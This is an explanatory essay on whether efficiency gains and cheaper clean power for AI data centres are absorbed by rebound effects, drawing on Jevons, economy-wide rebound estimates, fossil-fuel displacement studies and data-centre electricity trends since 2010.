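# AI data centres and the rebound effect: whether cheaper clean power is absorbed by new uses

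## The rebound effect and the argument about AI and clean power

The rebound effect is the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because people respond by using more. Someone who buys a more fuel-efficient car pays less for each kilometre, drives somewhat further, and so saves less petrol than the car's rating suggested. Sometimes the extra use outweighs the saving and total energy use goes up. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption.

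Artificial intelligence has revived the idea. Data centres are the buildings full of computers that run online services and AI models. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that put them at about 1.5 per cent of world electricity use in 2024, after five years of growth at 12 per cent a year. The usual proposed remedies are computers that do more with each kilowatt-hour and clean electricity in place of coal and gas. Critics answer that growing AI use will absorb the gains from both, leaving fossil fuel use about where it was.

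### Four claims and the replies to them

This criticism contains four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A person can accept one and reject the other three.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that cheaper computing will lead to more computing by reasoning models, AI systems that work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Most earlier computing services eventually reached the limits of their market or of human attention. A reasoning model performs better the longer it computes, so its operator can put any gain in efficiency into longer reasoning. Wiesner and colleagues expect this to happen even if hardware becomes ten times as efficient and software a thousand times. The usual reply is that demand for reasoning models will saturate too. Wiesner and colleagues document that more computation produces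 better answers, but they do not estimate how much customers will pay for them.

New clean power can meet new demand instead of replacing coal and gas. Suppose a new wind farm generates a terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) a year. If consumption is flat, other plants generate that much less. If a new data centre uses the terawatt-hour, coal and gas plants run as much as before. The wind farm's displacement (the coal or gas generation avoided by each extra unit of clean power) then depends on why the data centre came. If it would have come anyway, displacement is undiminished, because coal and gas generation would have risen without the wind farm. If the cheap wind power attracted it, displacement is close to zero. AI companies reply that they pay for new clean plants that nobody would have built without their contracts.

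When a buyer gives up gas, the price drops and other buyers burn some of what the first one saved. This is called fuel-market leakage. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) describes the same mechanism for oil. If efficiency cuts demand by 10 units at the old price, and buyers elsewhere then take 4 more because the price has fallen, consumption falls by only 6 units and 40 per cent of the saving is lost. The loss is larger when producers keep up their output as prices fall and when buyers respond strongly to lower prices. Defenders of emissions caps, which are legal limits on total emissions with tradable permits, reply that a cap solves this problem because total emissions cannot exceed the limit, whoever burns the fuel.

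One concern is that cheap power goes to uses of low value. Wiesner and colleagues name holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment; Jamieson (2025), in *Data Centres and Energy*, has similar doubts about cryptocurrency and image generation. Many economists would reply that the extra use is itself a benefit. Borenstein (2013), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound and Some Implications*, points out that standard analysis treats rebound as a gain in welfare, because people are adjusting to better prices. Gillingham and his co-authors add that this gain becomes a net loss only if the harm to others, such as pollution, exceeds the private benefit. Some enthusiasts welcome the Jevons paradox. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI by the token (the unit of text in which companies meter a language model's use), records the objection that such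 a tax would hold back the spread of cheap AI and the productivity it brings.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The standard measure compares the saving that occurs with the saving that engineers predicted:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Gillingham and colleagues give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model is expected to save 10 kilowatt-hours. If the responses of the owner and the market add 1 kilowatt-hour of use, the actual saving is 9 and the rebound is 1 − 9/10, or 10 per cent. A rebound of 100 per cent cancels the saving, and a rebound above 100 per cent, called backfire, means that electricity use rises.

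*The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, sorts the responses by where they occur. Direct rebound is greater use of the service that has become cheaper, as when a firm sends more AI requests because each one costs less. Indirect rebound covers the other responses, such as the firm spending its savings on business flights, or lower demand for energy reducing its price for everybody. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of the two, including any extra economic growth that the efficiency gain causes. It matters most for the climate and is the hardest to estimate.

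All of these terms refer to energy use caused by the efficiency gain. Energy use can also rise for other reasons, such as economic growth, and Gillingham and colleagues warn against calling every increase rebound. Kim and colleagues added an AI sector to a long-run model of the American energy system and varied its assumptions. Raising the price elasticity of demand (the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price changes by one per cent) from 0.2 to 1.2 changed AI's electricity use by at most 5 per cent. Raising the assumed response to income from 2.5 to 3.5 increased it by about 150 per cent by mid-century. In these results, economic growth drives AI's electricity use and price has little effect. But the price test held the energy needed for each computation constant, so it is a poor guide to a period in which computing becomes many times cheaper.

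### Why energy's share of the cost matters

How large should direct rebound be? The answer starts from an identity that Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, use in their derivation:

energy use = service / energy efficiency

If the amount of service stays the same, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency cuts energy use by about 1 per cent. It also makes the service cheaper. Electricity is only one of the costs of computing, though, alongside chips, buildings and staff. Call energy's share of the total cost s. The 1 per cent gain then lowers the total cost by s per cent. With a price elasticity of e (as a positive number), customers buy s × e per cent more of the service, and the net result is:

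change in energy use = (−1 + s × e) per cent

So for a small improvement, the rebound is s × e. The derivation assumes that the provider passes the whole saving on to customers. Jamieson expects data-centre operators to spend the saving on more computation instead. In that case, users get a better product at the old price, and the formula understates the response.

Take s = 0.1 and e = 1.5. Both numbers are illustrative. The table shows what follows from three different changes.

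| What changes | Cost of the service | Use | Energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency doubles, other costs stay the same | −5% | +8% | −46% | 8% |
| Energy efficiency doubles and every cost halves | −50% | 2.8 times | +41% | 183% |
| The power price halves, efficiency stays the same | −5% | +8% | +8% | no saving expected |

In the top row, doubling efficiency halves a power bill that was 10 per cent of the cost. The price falls by 5 per cent, and customers use about 8 per cent more. Energy use falls by 46 per cent instead of the 50 per cent engineers expected, so the rebound is about 8 per cent of the expected saving. The formula for small changes would give 15 per cent, which is too high here because each further point of efficiency saves less money than the one before. *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, part I* (Heun et al., 2025) sets out a framework for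 such larger price falls, and for services of which people already have enough, where a single fixed elasticity can mislead.

The middle row describes an advance that reduces the need for chips as well as power. The price halves, and use rises to 2.8 times its old level. Each unit needs half the energy, so total energy use rises by 41 per cent. This is backfire, and it occurs with the same gain in energy efficiency and the same customers.

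When energy makes up a tenth of the cost, an improvement in energy efficiency alone produces backfire only if the elasticity is above 10, which is hard to imagine. If all costs fall together, an elasticity above 1 is enough. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) lists published estimates for cloud computing that run from about 0.5 to 1.2. Halving every cost would cut energy use by 29 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it by 15 per cent at 1.2.

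Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that in computing, better energy efficiency has long gone together with cheaper equipment. In a later review, Sorrell warns of large rebounds wherever an improvement saves capital and labour as well as energy. The middle row is therefore probably the more realistic one for AI, though it is debatable whether all of its extra use counts as rebound. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a pure gain in energy efficiency, with everything else about the product unchanged, from a gain bundled with other changes. The 8 per cent is the relevant figure for the effect of a more efficient chip by itself, but a forecast of power demand from the next generation of AI hardware needs to include the whole bundle.

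On these assumptions, halving the price of electricity by any means raises total use of the service by only about 8 per cent (bottom row), so cheap wind or solar power would not by itself cause a large increase in computing. But a single region that halves its power price may attract many data centres that would otherwise have been built elsewhere.

An elasticity describes how people respond to a lower price for something they already buy, so it doesn't cover AI services that had no predecessor. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) applies efficiency and rebound to the energy that existing services use, then adds the energy for entirely new services as a separate term. If new services use a lot of energy, total use can rise even when rebound in existing services is low.

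### What Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford found

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, take a much broader view than the price formula. Their target is the expectation that better hardware and software will shrink AI's environmental footprint without further intervention. They distinguish eight indirect effects, in three groups:

- Material effects include substitution, as when AI images replace artwork; scale, as models grow; and space, as devices shrink while data centres get bigger.
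- Economic effects are direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound. The last of these is a separate category here, for far-reaching changes in the economy, where Sorrell uses the term for the total.
- Behavioural effects include induction, for which their example is targeted advertising that leads people to buy more, and time rebound, when people fill the hours that AI saves them with other activities that use energy.

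Luccioni and colleagues think the substitution effects on the list are probably good for the environment, though few direct comparisons exist.

Their evidence for direct rebound consists mostly of two cases in which efficiency improved while sales or consumption grew. Nvidia's chips became more efficient, yet the company shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before. Data centres lost less energy to cooling and other overheads, yet their total consumption rose. Both cases are consistent with rebound, but AI could also have become popular for its new abilities and grown even at constant efficiency. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites more direct evidence from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which reported that its electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency improvements had stimulated "additional novel AI use cases". This is Meta's interpretation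 of its own growth, and it does not include an estimate of what demand would have been otherwise.

Luccioni and colleagues also discuss the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took relatively little computing power to train. Because it reasons at length, it needs more computation for each answer than earlier approaches. A saving in training can therefore be accompanied by higher consumption in inference, the running of a finished model.

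The other economic examples fit the paper's definitions less closely. For indirect rebound, Luccioni and colleagues cite smart speakers and refrigerators, and Apple's AI features, which run only on recent iPhones and so push people to upgrade. These products add to consumption, but the paper's definition requires that savings on AI pay for them, and they don't. The economy-wide example is the power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity at agreed terms. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google accounted for almost 30 per cent of the world's corporate purchases under such contracts in 2020, and the paper notes that these contracts make renewable plants less risky to finance. That is hardly a lost saving, and if anything it supports the industry's reply that its demand pays for new clean supply.

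The paper does not estimate AI's rebound as a percentage, because companies treat the details of their AI use as trade secrets and AI is defined so loosely that growth due to AI is hard to separate from growth that would have happened anyway. It is also unclear how far better optimisation offsets the move to larger models. Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. One study the paper cites finds that automation in homes and workplaces raises resource use overall, while Google found that AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4 per cent. The paper acknowledges that Jevons's paradox explains less in an economy with many interacting causes, and that similar alarms about computing during the dot-com boom proved wrong. It calls for companies to disclose which models they deploy, in which sectors and for what purposes, along with records of environmental impact from before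 AI arrived for comparison.

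## What happened before AI: British coal, energy efficiency and fossil fuels

Two kinds of evidence from before AI bear on these claims. Studies of rebound estimate how much of the expected saving from an efficiency gain people used up. Studies of displacement estimate how much less coal, oil and gas a country burned because it added clean power. These are separate questions and can have different answers, although it is easy to confuse them under the name of the Jevons paradox. A new dam, for example, adds clean power without making anything more efficient.

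### Jevons on coal and steam engines

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared the country would run short of cheap coal. A common reassurance was that better engines and furnaces would get more work out of each ton. There seemed to be plenty of room for improvement, since a good engine of the day did about a sixth of the work its coal could in theory do.

Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865) rejects the idea that using coal more efficiently reduces total consumption. Jevons pointed out that the coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one uses. If blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that they burn more coal in total than before. Even if total coal use didn't rise within the iron industry, Jevons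 expected cheaper iron to stimulate other industries that burn coal, which is close to what economists now call indirect rebound.

Much of the evidence comes from the steam engine. The work an engine could do with a bushel of coal rose ten- to fifteen-fold in less than a century. The earliest engines burned so much coal that hardly anyone could afford to run them. The engineer James Brindley inspected one and decided that it could not compete with horses or wind until it used less. Greater efficiency therefore made engines worth buying for new users, as well as encouraging existing users to run theirs longer. A price elasticity estimated from existing users would miss the demand from new ones.

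In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, while the iron industry's total coal consumption rose tenfold. These two figures alone don't show that the first change caused the second, although they look like large-scale backfire. If coal per ton fell to exactly a third, iron output must have risen thirtyfold. Even if coal were the only cost of making iron, so that the price also fell to a third, demand would have needed a price elasticity of about 3 for the saving in coal to explain the whole increase. If coal were half the cost, the price would have fallen by only a third, and the elasticity would have had to be above 8.

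Demand for iron was also growing for other reasons. Britain was building railways in those decades and would have wanted a great deal of iron even at the old price. Jevons quotes a Victorian author who wrote that the fuel-saving hot blast had caused the growth of the iron trade only "in some part". Showing backfire requires an estimate of how much coal Scotland would have burned with the old furnaces, and Jevons did not attempt one.

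Jevons's possible answer is that efficient engines themselves produced the railways and the rising incomes. He wrote that Britain's whole industrial system had arisen chiefly from successive economies in the use of coal. That may well be true, but it makes the claim that efficiency increased coal use almost impossible to test, because nearly any growth in coal use then counts as a result of efficiency.

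Jevons also excluded coal burned at home, about a third of British consumption, from his argument, a limit that later accounts tend to leave out. He reasoned that families who made do with a smaller fire would mostly leave the saved coal in the ground for later generations. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (Clark and Foster, 2001) records that in 1936 John Maynard Keynes found the case about coal "over-strained and exaggerated". The passage on efficiency nevertheless remains a founding text of ecological economics.

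### Estimates of economy-wide rebound

Economists have since tried to make the missing comparison. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) surveys estimates for whole economies and adds a new one for the United States. One model in the survey shows why rebound estimates are usually small for households and large for economies. When Austrian households in the model use fossil fuels 10 per cent more efficiently, the economy-wide rebound is 65 per cent, but only 8 to 12 per cent is direct.

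A study of household heating or driving measures the rebound in one service. That rebound is limited because fuel is only part of what the service costs and people want only so much of it, much as Jevons supposed of the domestic fire. A family whose heating becomes more efficient turns the thermostat up a little and spends the rest of the saving on other things. Making those things takes energy that doesn't appear on the family's heating bill. Businesses respond as well. More efficient cars can increase demand for cars, and therefore for steel, rubber and plastic. An economy-wide model adds up all these responses, so a direct rebound of 10 per cent and a total rebound of 65 per cent can both be correct.

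Most economy-wide figures come from simulations. The modeller starts from accounts of what industries and households buy from one another, raises energy efficiency, and compares the result with the same economy without the improvement. In a British model with 25 sectors, a 5 per cent gain in efficiency cuts energy use by 3.5 per cent in the short run and 2.5 per cent after about 25 years. Other researchers have fitted statistical models to historical data.

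| Economy | Method | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, all sectors | Simulation | 30% at first, 50% in the long run |
| Scotland, oil used in commercial transport | Simulation | 37% at first, 38% in the long run |
| Austria, households | Simulation | 65% |
| Spain, households | Simulation | 75% on average |
| Spain, whole economy | Simulation | 87% in the long run |
| United States and United Kingdom, 1980–2010 | Statistical | 13% |
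| China, 1980–2010 | Statistical | Over 100% |
| United States, 1995–2009 | Statistical | 104% |
| United States, 1973–2016 | Statistical | About 100% after four years |
| 55 countries, 1980–2010 | Statistical | 90% at first, −36% in the long run |

A negative rebound, as in the last row, means that energy use fell by more than the efficiency gain alone would predict. The three American estimates cover overlapping years but range from 13 to 104 per cent, so most of the spread must come from the methods. Simulations also depend on their assumptions. They generally assume perfect competition, and Santetti considers their sensitivity to assumed elasticities the main reason their results differ so much.

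Santetti's own estimate uses American data from 1976 to 2024 on energy use, economic activity and the price of oil. The model predicts each of these from recent values of all three. When energy use drops by more than activity and prices can explain, Santetti counts the drop as a gain in efficiency and follows energy use over the next five years. If energy use starts 1 per cent lower and is 0.2 per cent lower a year later, the rebound after one year is 80 per cent. The relationships in the model can change over time, so Santetti could compare booms and recessions from 1980 to 2020.

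In the main version of the model, rebound is between 69 and 87 per cent after one year and between 94 and 100 per cent after three. It hardly differs between booms and recessions. Rebound is highest in the cycle that began in 1990, when energy was getting cheaper and the economy was growing fast. The central estimate for that cycle in the monthly data is 100.2 per cent, with a likely range of about 96 to 104, so the evidence of backfire is weak.

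Two features of the method also push the result towards 100 per cent. Santetti has no direct measurement of efficiency, so a mild winter could look like an efficiency gain. Energy use would return to normal the following year without any rebound, but the formula would still give 100 per cent. Santetti also removes the long-run trend from the energy figures before making the estimates. This leaves only temporary ups and downs, in which a permanent saving would be hard to find. The results are therefore much better evidence of how quickly energy use returns to normal than of the level it finally reaches.

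These estimates make it likely that economies lose a substantial part of the savings engineers predict, often half or more, but they don't establish that backfire is normal. They also suggest that the low figures for households are a poor guide to AI, at least where firms buy computing to produce something else. In that respect, a data centre is closer to Jevons's blast furnace than to his domestic fire. Policy can also reduce the rebound. In the Austrian model, a 43 per cent tax on fossil fuel use cancels it.

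### York's test of whether clean energy displaces fossil fuels

Jevons was just as pessimistic about replacing coal with another source of power. An ordinary windmill had the power of seven horses at most, so the Dowlais ironworks in Wales would have needed about a thousand large windmills. Water power was cheap but available only in particular places, and steam had been replacing it for decades.

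Clean sources are far more capable now. The open question is how much fossil fuel they replace. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, tested the assumption, which is implicit in many energy forecasts, that each unit of non-fossil energy takes the place of one unit of fossil energy. The main regression has this form:

fossil electricity per person = b × non-fossil electricity per person + effect of income + country effect + year effect

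York fitted it to World Bank data for 132 nations from 1960 to 2009, with one observation for each nation and year. The country effect controls for whatever stays constant within a nation, such as its geography, and the year effect controls for whatever affects all nations at once, such as world energy prices. GDP per person stands in for the demand for electricity. York included its square and cube because energy use does not rise in a straight line with income. The coefficient b gives the change in fossil generation that accompanies one extra kilowatt-hour from other sources. It would be −1 if each extra kilowatt-hour replaced one from fossil fuels, and 0 if it replaced none.

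The estimate was −0.089. On York's reading, a country has to generate more than 11 kilowatt-hours of non-fossil electricity to displace one kilowatt-hour from coal, oil or gas. Controlling for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population as well made it nearly 13. For all energy use, including transport and heating, the ratio was between about 5 and 8 to 1. York also separated the sources of electricity:

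| Source | Coefficient | Kilowatt-hours needed to displace one from fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −0.221 | 4.5 |
| Hydropower | −0.099 | 10 |
| Wind, solar and other renewables | +0.048, statistically no different from zero | No displacement found |

The last row has little bearing on today's wind and solar power. These sources made up less than 4 per cent of non-fossil energy in the data, and York cautions that their potential is hard to judge from such a small share. Hydropower may score lower than nuclear because governments often build dams partly for irrigation or flood control.

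York attributes the low figures partly to existing infrastructure, which locks countries into fossil fuels, and partly to the political and economic power of the fossil fuel industry. York thinks a policy that directly suppresses fossil fuel use, such as a carbon tax, would probably do much more than building clean plants alone. York also acknowledges that displacement could be stronger in places with explicit policies to cut emissions, such as California.

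### Why demand growth could explain the result

Growing demand is another possible explanation. A country that is connecting villages to the grid and opening factories might see demand grow by 100 units and meet it with 50 units of hydropower and 50 of coal. Without the dams it would have burned coal for all 100, so each unit of hydropower has displaced a unit of coal. But hydropower and coal rise together in the statistics, so a regression will show no displacement unless its controls capture the growth in demand.

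Fossil generation equals total generation minus non-fossil generation. A coefficient of −0.089 therefore means that total generation was 0.911 kilowatt-hours higher for each extra kilowatt-hour of non-fossil electricity, with income and the other controls held constant. Cheap hydropower may have attracted aluminium smelters and other heavy users, or demand may have been rising anyway while governments built every kind of plant to meet it. York's regression is consistent with both explanations, but the dams displaced little fossil generation only in the first case.

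GDP captures part of the growth in demand, but it doesn't capture differences in how fast countries with the same income extend their grids and electrify their industries. The additional controls hardly changed the coefficient, which supports York's result. York also split the sample at the median income. If fast-growing poor countries were responsible for the result, displacement should have been clearly higher in the richer half, but York found no significant difference. This test is only partial, because electricity use also grew in richer countries for most of the fifty years.

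### A later study with a very different figure

Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, re-examined the question using data from 146 nations up to 2021. The variables are much the same as York's, but the model estimates a separate displacement coefficient for each nation. The average is −0.79, so about 1.3 units of clean electricity displace one unit of fossil electricity, compared with 11 in York's estimate. Sikirica describes the result as partial displacement and consistent with York. However, the standard error is 0.18, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly −1.14 to −0.44. That range includes full displacement (−1), but York's figure is well outside it.

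The additional years probably don't explain the difference, since Sikirica found no significant change over the decades in most groups of countries. The method of averaging may matter more. York fitted one coefficient to all nations together, which gives the most influence to those where non-fossil generation per person varied most. Sikirica left out nations with fewer than a million people, including Iceland, which has greatly expanded hydropower and geothermal power and has almost no fossil generation left to displace. Such choices might change the answer from 11 to 1.3, which is a reason not to treat either number as a law.

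Sikirica was mainly interested in differences between groups of countries, sorted by their position in world trade. In the "core" of the trading system the coefficient is −0.38, or about 2.6 units of clean power for each unit displaced, but the standard error is 0.26, so the coefficient is not clearly different from zero. The core includes China, India and Pakistan as well as the United States and Germany, so it is not simply a group of rich countries. Displacement was stronger in the intermediate group, which includes Colombia, Morocco and Vietnam. Sikirica gives this group's coefficient as −1.25, but that is the difference from the core. The paper's own formula gives −1.63, which would mean that total generation falls whenever clean power rises. That is hard to accept as an effect of clean power, and suggests that the estimate also reflects other changes in those countries.

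Sikirica partly attributes weak displacement in the core to wind and solar replacing nuclear power, as in Germany. This has happened, and it means that new wind farms there cut less coal than they could have. But it can't explain the coefficient. Sikirica counts nuclear as non-fossil, so replacing it with wind or solar leaves both sides of the regression unchanged.

### Clean power and demand growth in 2025 and 2026

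York's data end in 2009, when solar power was negligible. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an energy think tank, clean power met all of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports that demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours and clean generation by 887, while fossil generation fell by 0.2 per cent. Wind and solar together met 99 per cent of the growth in demand, and solar alone met three-quarters.

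Fossil-fuel power generation failed to grow in four years this century before 2025. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* reports that Ember regards the 2025 fall as the first caused by a structural shift to clean power, since earlier declines followed economic crises or other one-off events.

A simple before-and-after comparison of the same figures can be misleading. Clean generation rose by 887 terawatt-hours and demand by 849, so fossil generation fell by about 38. That is 23 units of new clean power for each unit of decline in fossil power, an even worse ratio than York's. But if demand would have grown just as much without the new plants, coal and gas would have had to supply all 849 terawatt-hours of that growth, and the new clean power therefore displaced an equal amount of fossil power.

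Some of the growth in demand may have depended on the new supply. But for York's coefficient to hold in 2025, the new clean power would have to have caused about 808 of the 849 terawatt-hours of growth. Without it, world demand would have grown by barely 0.1 per cent. That is very hard to believe in a year when the world economy was expanding, so for recent global growth, displacement is probably much closer to one for one than to one for eleven. A single region with unusually cheap power could still be different.

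Even full displacement would not guarantee that fossil fuel use falls. Over the past decade wind and solar power expanded fivefold, yet the world's use of coal grew by 6 per cent, of oil by 9 per cent and of gas by 21 per cent, according to data in Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. These totals include transport, heating and industry, where wind and solar have had much less effect than in power generation. The International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* estimates that low-emissions technology installed since 2019 now avoids as much fossil fuel each year as Latin America's entire energy demand. This is compatible with rising fossil fuel use because the agency compares actual use with what it would otherwise have been. Its estimate therefore depends on the kind of assumption about displacement that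 York questioned.

Ember's *From OECD to emerging markets* finds that electricity generation from fossil fuels has already peaked in the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy, and is now falling in large emerging economies too. Apart from the pandemic year of 2020, this is the first decline in those economies this century.

The decline in fossil generation may not continue every year. In July 2026 the International Energy Agency forecast that global electricity demand would grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027, up from 3 per cent in 2025 (Xinhua, *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source*, 2026). On its figures, demand would grow by about 1,030 terawatt-hours in 2026. The agency expected renewable generation to rise by more than 8 per cent, or roughly 760 terawatt-hours, including about 600 from solar. Nuclear power, gas and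 coal would have to cover the remaining 270 or so. If nuclear cannot supply all of that, fossil generation will rise again in 2026, even as renewables overtake coal as the world's largest source of electricity.

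## Data-centre electricity since 2010

From 2010 to about 2018, the amount of computing done by data centres rose several-fold while their electricity use stayed almost flat. Their electricity use has more than doubled since then, although computers have kept getting more efficient. The first period looks like evidence against the Jevons paradox and the second like evidence for it, but the evidence is less clear than it seems in both cases.

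### Why electricity use hardly rose between 2010 and 2018

Nobody compiled official statistics on the world's data-centre electricity use, so researchers had to estimate it. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) describes two methods. A bottom-up estimate counts the servers, storage drives and network devices in use and adds up the electricity needed to run and cool them. An extrapolation takes an old bottom-up figure and scales it up in line with something easier to observe, such as internet traffic. Bottom-up studies take a lot of work and appeared rarely, so people used extrapolations in the meantime. Some of these suggested that consumption had doubled since 2010.

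*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), a paper in *Science* by Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and three co-authors, estimates from the bottom up that data centres used 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 and 205 in 2018, a rise of only 6 per cent. Over the same years, storage capacity grew 26-fold, data-centre internet traffic grew 11-fold, and the number of compute instances (the virtual computers that run customers' programs) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Energy use per instance therefore fell by about 20 per cent a year. Koomey summarises these results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

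Much of this came from running machines fuller. A server that is doing nothing still draws a lot of power, as a formula in the International Energy Agency's model shows (Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*):

power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × share of capacity in use

Suppose a server draws 200 watts when idle and 400 at full load. Ten such servers, each 10 per cent busy, draw 220 watts each, or 2,200 in total. Virtualisation software lets several applications share one machine, so the same work fits on two servers that are 50 per cent busy. These draw 300 watts each, or 600 in total, which saves 73 per cent of the electricity without more efficient hardware. The wattages are illustrative, but the fivefold reduction in machines is realistic. Koomey reports that servers per workload fell by a factor of five, and the world's stock of servers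 grew by only 30 per cent.

Servers also became more efficient, needing about a quarter as much energy for the same work, and storage drives needed about a tenth as much per terabyte. Meanwhile, companies moved their computing from their own server rooms to cloud providers' large sites, which have much more efficient cooling. The industry measures this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 2, cooling and other overheads use as much electricity as the computers do. The average PUE fell by a quarter between 2010 and 2018.

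### Which savings could happen only once

PUE cannot fall below 1. Google's is 1.09, according to its chief sustainability officer (Brandt 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*), so even if cooling took no energy, Google would save only about 8 per cent of its data-centre electricity. Other operators have more room to improve, as Spencer and colleagues put the world average at 1.38 in 2025. Bringing every site down to Google's level would save about 21 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity, or roughly a year and a half of growth at the 2025 rate.

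The move to large sites is also well advanced. Companies' own server rooms used 115 of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres consumed in 2025. If their equipment ran at the PUE of the largest sites, they would save about 46 terawatt-hours, less than the 69 by which data centres' worldwide consumption grew that year. Virtualisation has a limit too, because a server already running at half capacity can at most double its work.

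Chips, by contrast, can improve with each generation. The performance per watt of leading AI processors has risen by 30 to 40 per cent a year over the past decade, though Spencer and colleagues note that the gains are gradually slowing.

The *Science* paper allowed for these limits, judging that existing technology could keep electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing after 2018. Computing had doubled about every three years over the previous eight, and at that pace the next doubling would have been complete around 2021. Masanet and Lei warned in March 2020 that demand, particularly from AI, might grow faster than efficiency during the coming decade.

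### Growth since the plateau

| Year | Electricity use of the world's data centres (TWh) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 194 | Koomey |
| 2018 | 205 | Koomey |
| 2023 | 360 | Spencer and colleagues |
| 2024 | 416 | Spencer and colleagues |
| 2025 | 485 | Spencer and colleagues |
| 2030 | 945 (projection) | Spencer and colleagues |

The change of direction is clear, but the exact growth between 2018 and 2023 is uncertain because the two sets of estimates come from different models. In 2025, data-centre consumption rose by 17 per cent, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent (IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*).

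AI accounts for most of the recent growth. Consumption at AI-focused data centres, which house large numbers of specialised AI chips, rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Ritchie puts their total at 155 terawatt-hours in *How much electricity does AI consume?* That implies an increase of about 52 terawatt-hours, or three-quarters of the whole sector's growth. Consumption at all other data centres grew by only 5 or 6 per cent.

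In *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) see growth in data-centre electricity use accelerating as early as 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They attribute this to cloud computing, online media and social networks as well as AI.

Google's accounts show that it consumed 43.6 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than 97 per cent of it in its data centres (New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*). Its electricity demand rose by 37 per cent in 2025, after 27 per cent the year before, and is now about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

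The agency expects AI-focused sites to use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, three times as much as in 2025. Its four scenarios for all data centres range from 833 to 1,008 terawatt-hours in 2030 and from 942 to 1,637 in 2035. The 2030 range is narrow because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit how fast anyone can build. The model also starts from expected server shipments, not from the tasks people will want AI to do.

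In the High Efficiency Case, better software and hardware reduce consumption in 2030 to 868 terawatt-hours, 77 below the central projection. Spencer and colleagues assume that demand for AI and other digital services is the same in both cases, so the estimated saving does not account for any rebound.

### Users, tasks and energy per task

The electricity that goes into answering AI requests is a product of three numbers:

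energy = users × tasks per user × energy per task

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for any given kind of AI task has been falling tenfold or more each year. Google reported that the energy for a typical Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours, which is about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds.

Part of this decline may be as hard to repeat as the savings from virtualisation. Spencer and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Improvements in chips add a factor of about 1.35. If both trends applied fully to running finished models, they would explain a fall of about fourfold a year. The rest of a 33-fold fall would have to come from other changes, such as using smaller models for easy questions or processing many users' requests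 together to keep chips busy. Processing requests together can save little more energy once the chips are fully used.

Simple questions now need so little electricity that even enormous numbers of them hardly matter. People make roughly 10 billion internet searches a day. If an AI query replaced every one of them, and each took a generous 1 watt-hour, the total would be:

10 billion × 1 watt-hour × 365 days = 3.65 terawatt-hours a year

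That is less than 1 per cent of data-centre electricity use. It would be about 1.2 terawatt-hours at OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query.

Other tasks need far more. Generating an image can take about ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much. Spencer and colleagues also give estimates for text and for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a job in several steps:

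| Task | Electricity used by the AI chips |
|---|---|
| Text answer from a medium-sized model | 0.05 watt-hours |
| Text answer from a large model | 0.31 watt-hours |
| Agent that reasons at length, with four to six calls to the model | 50 watt-hours |

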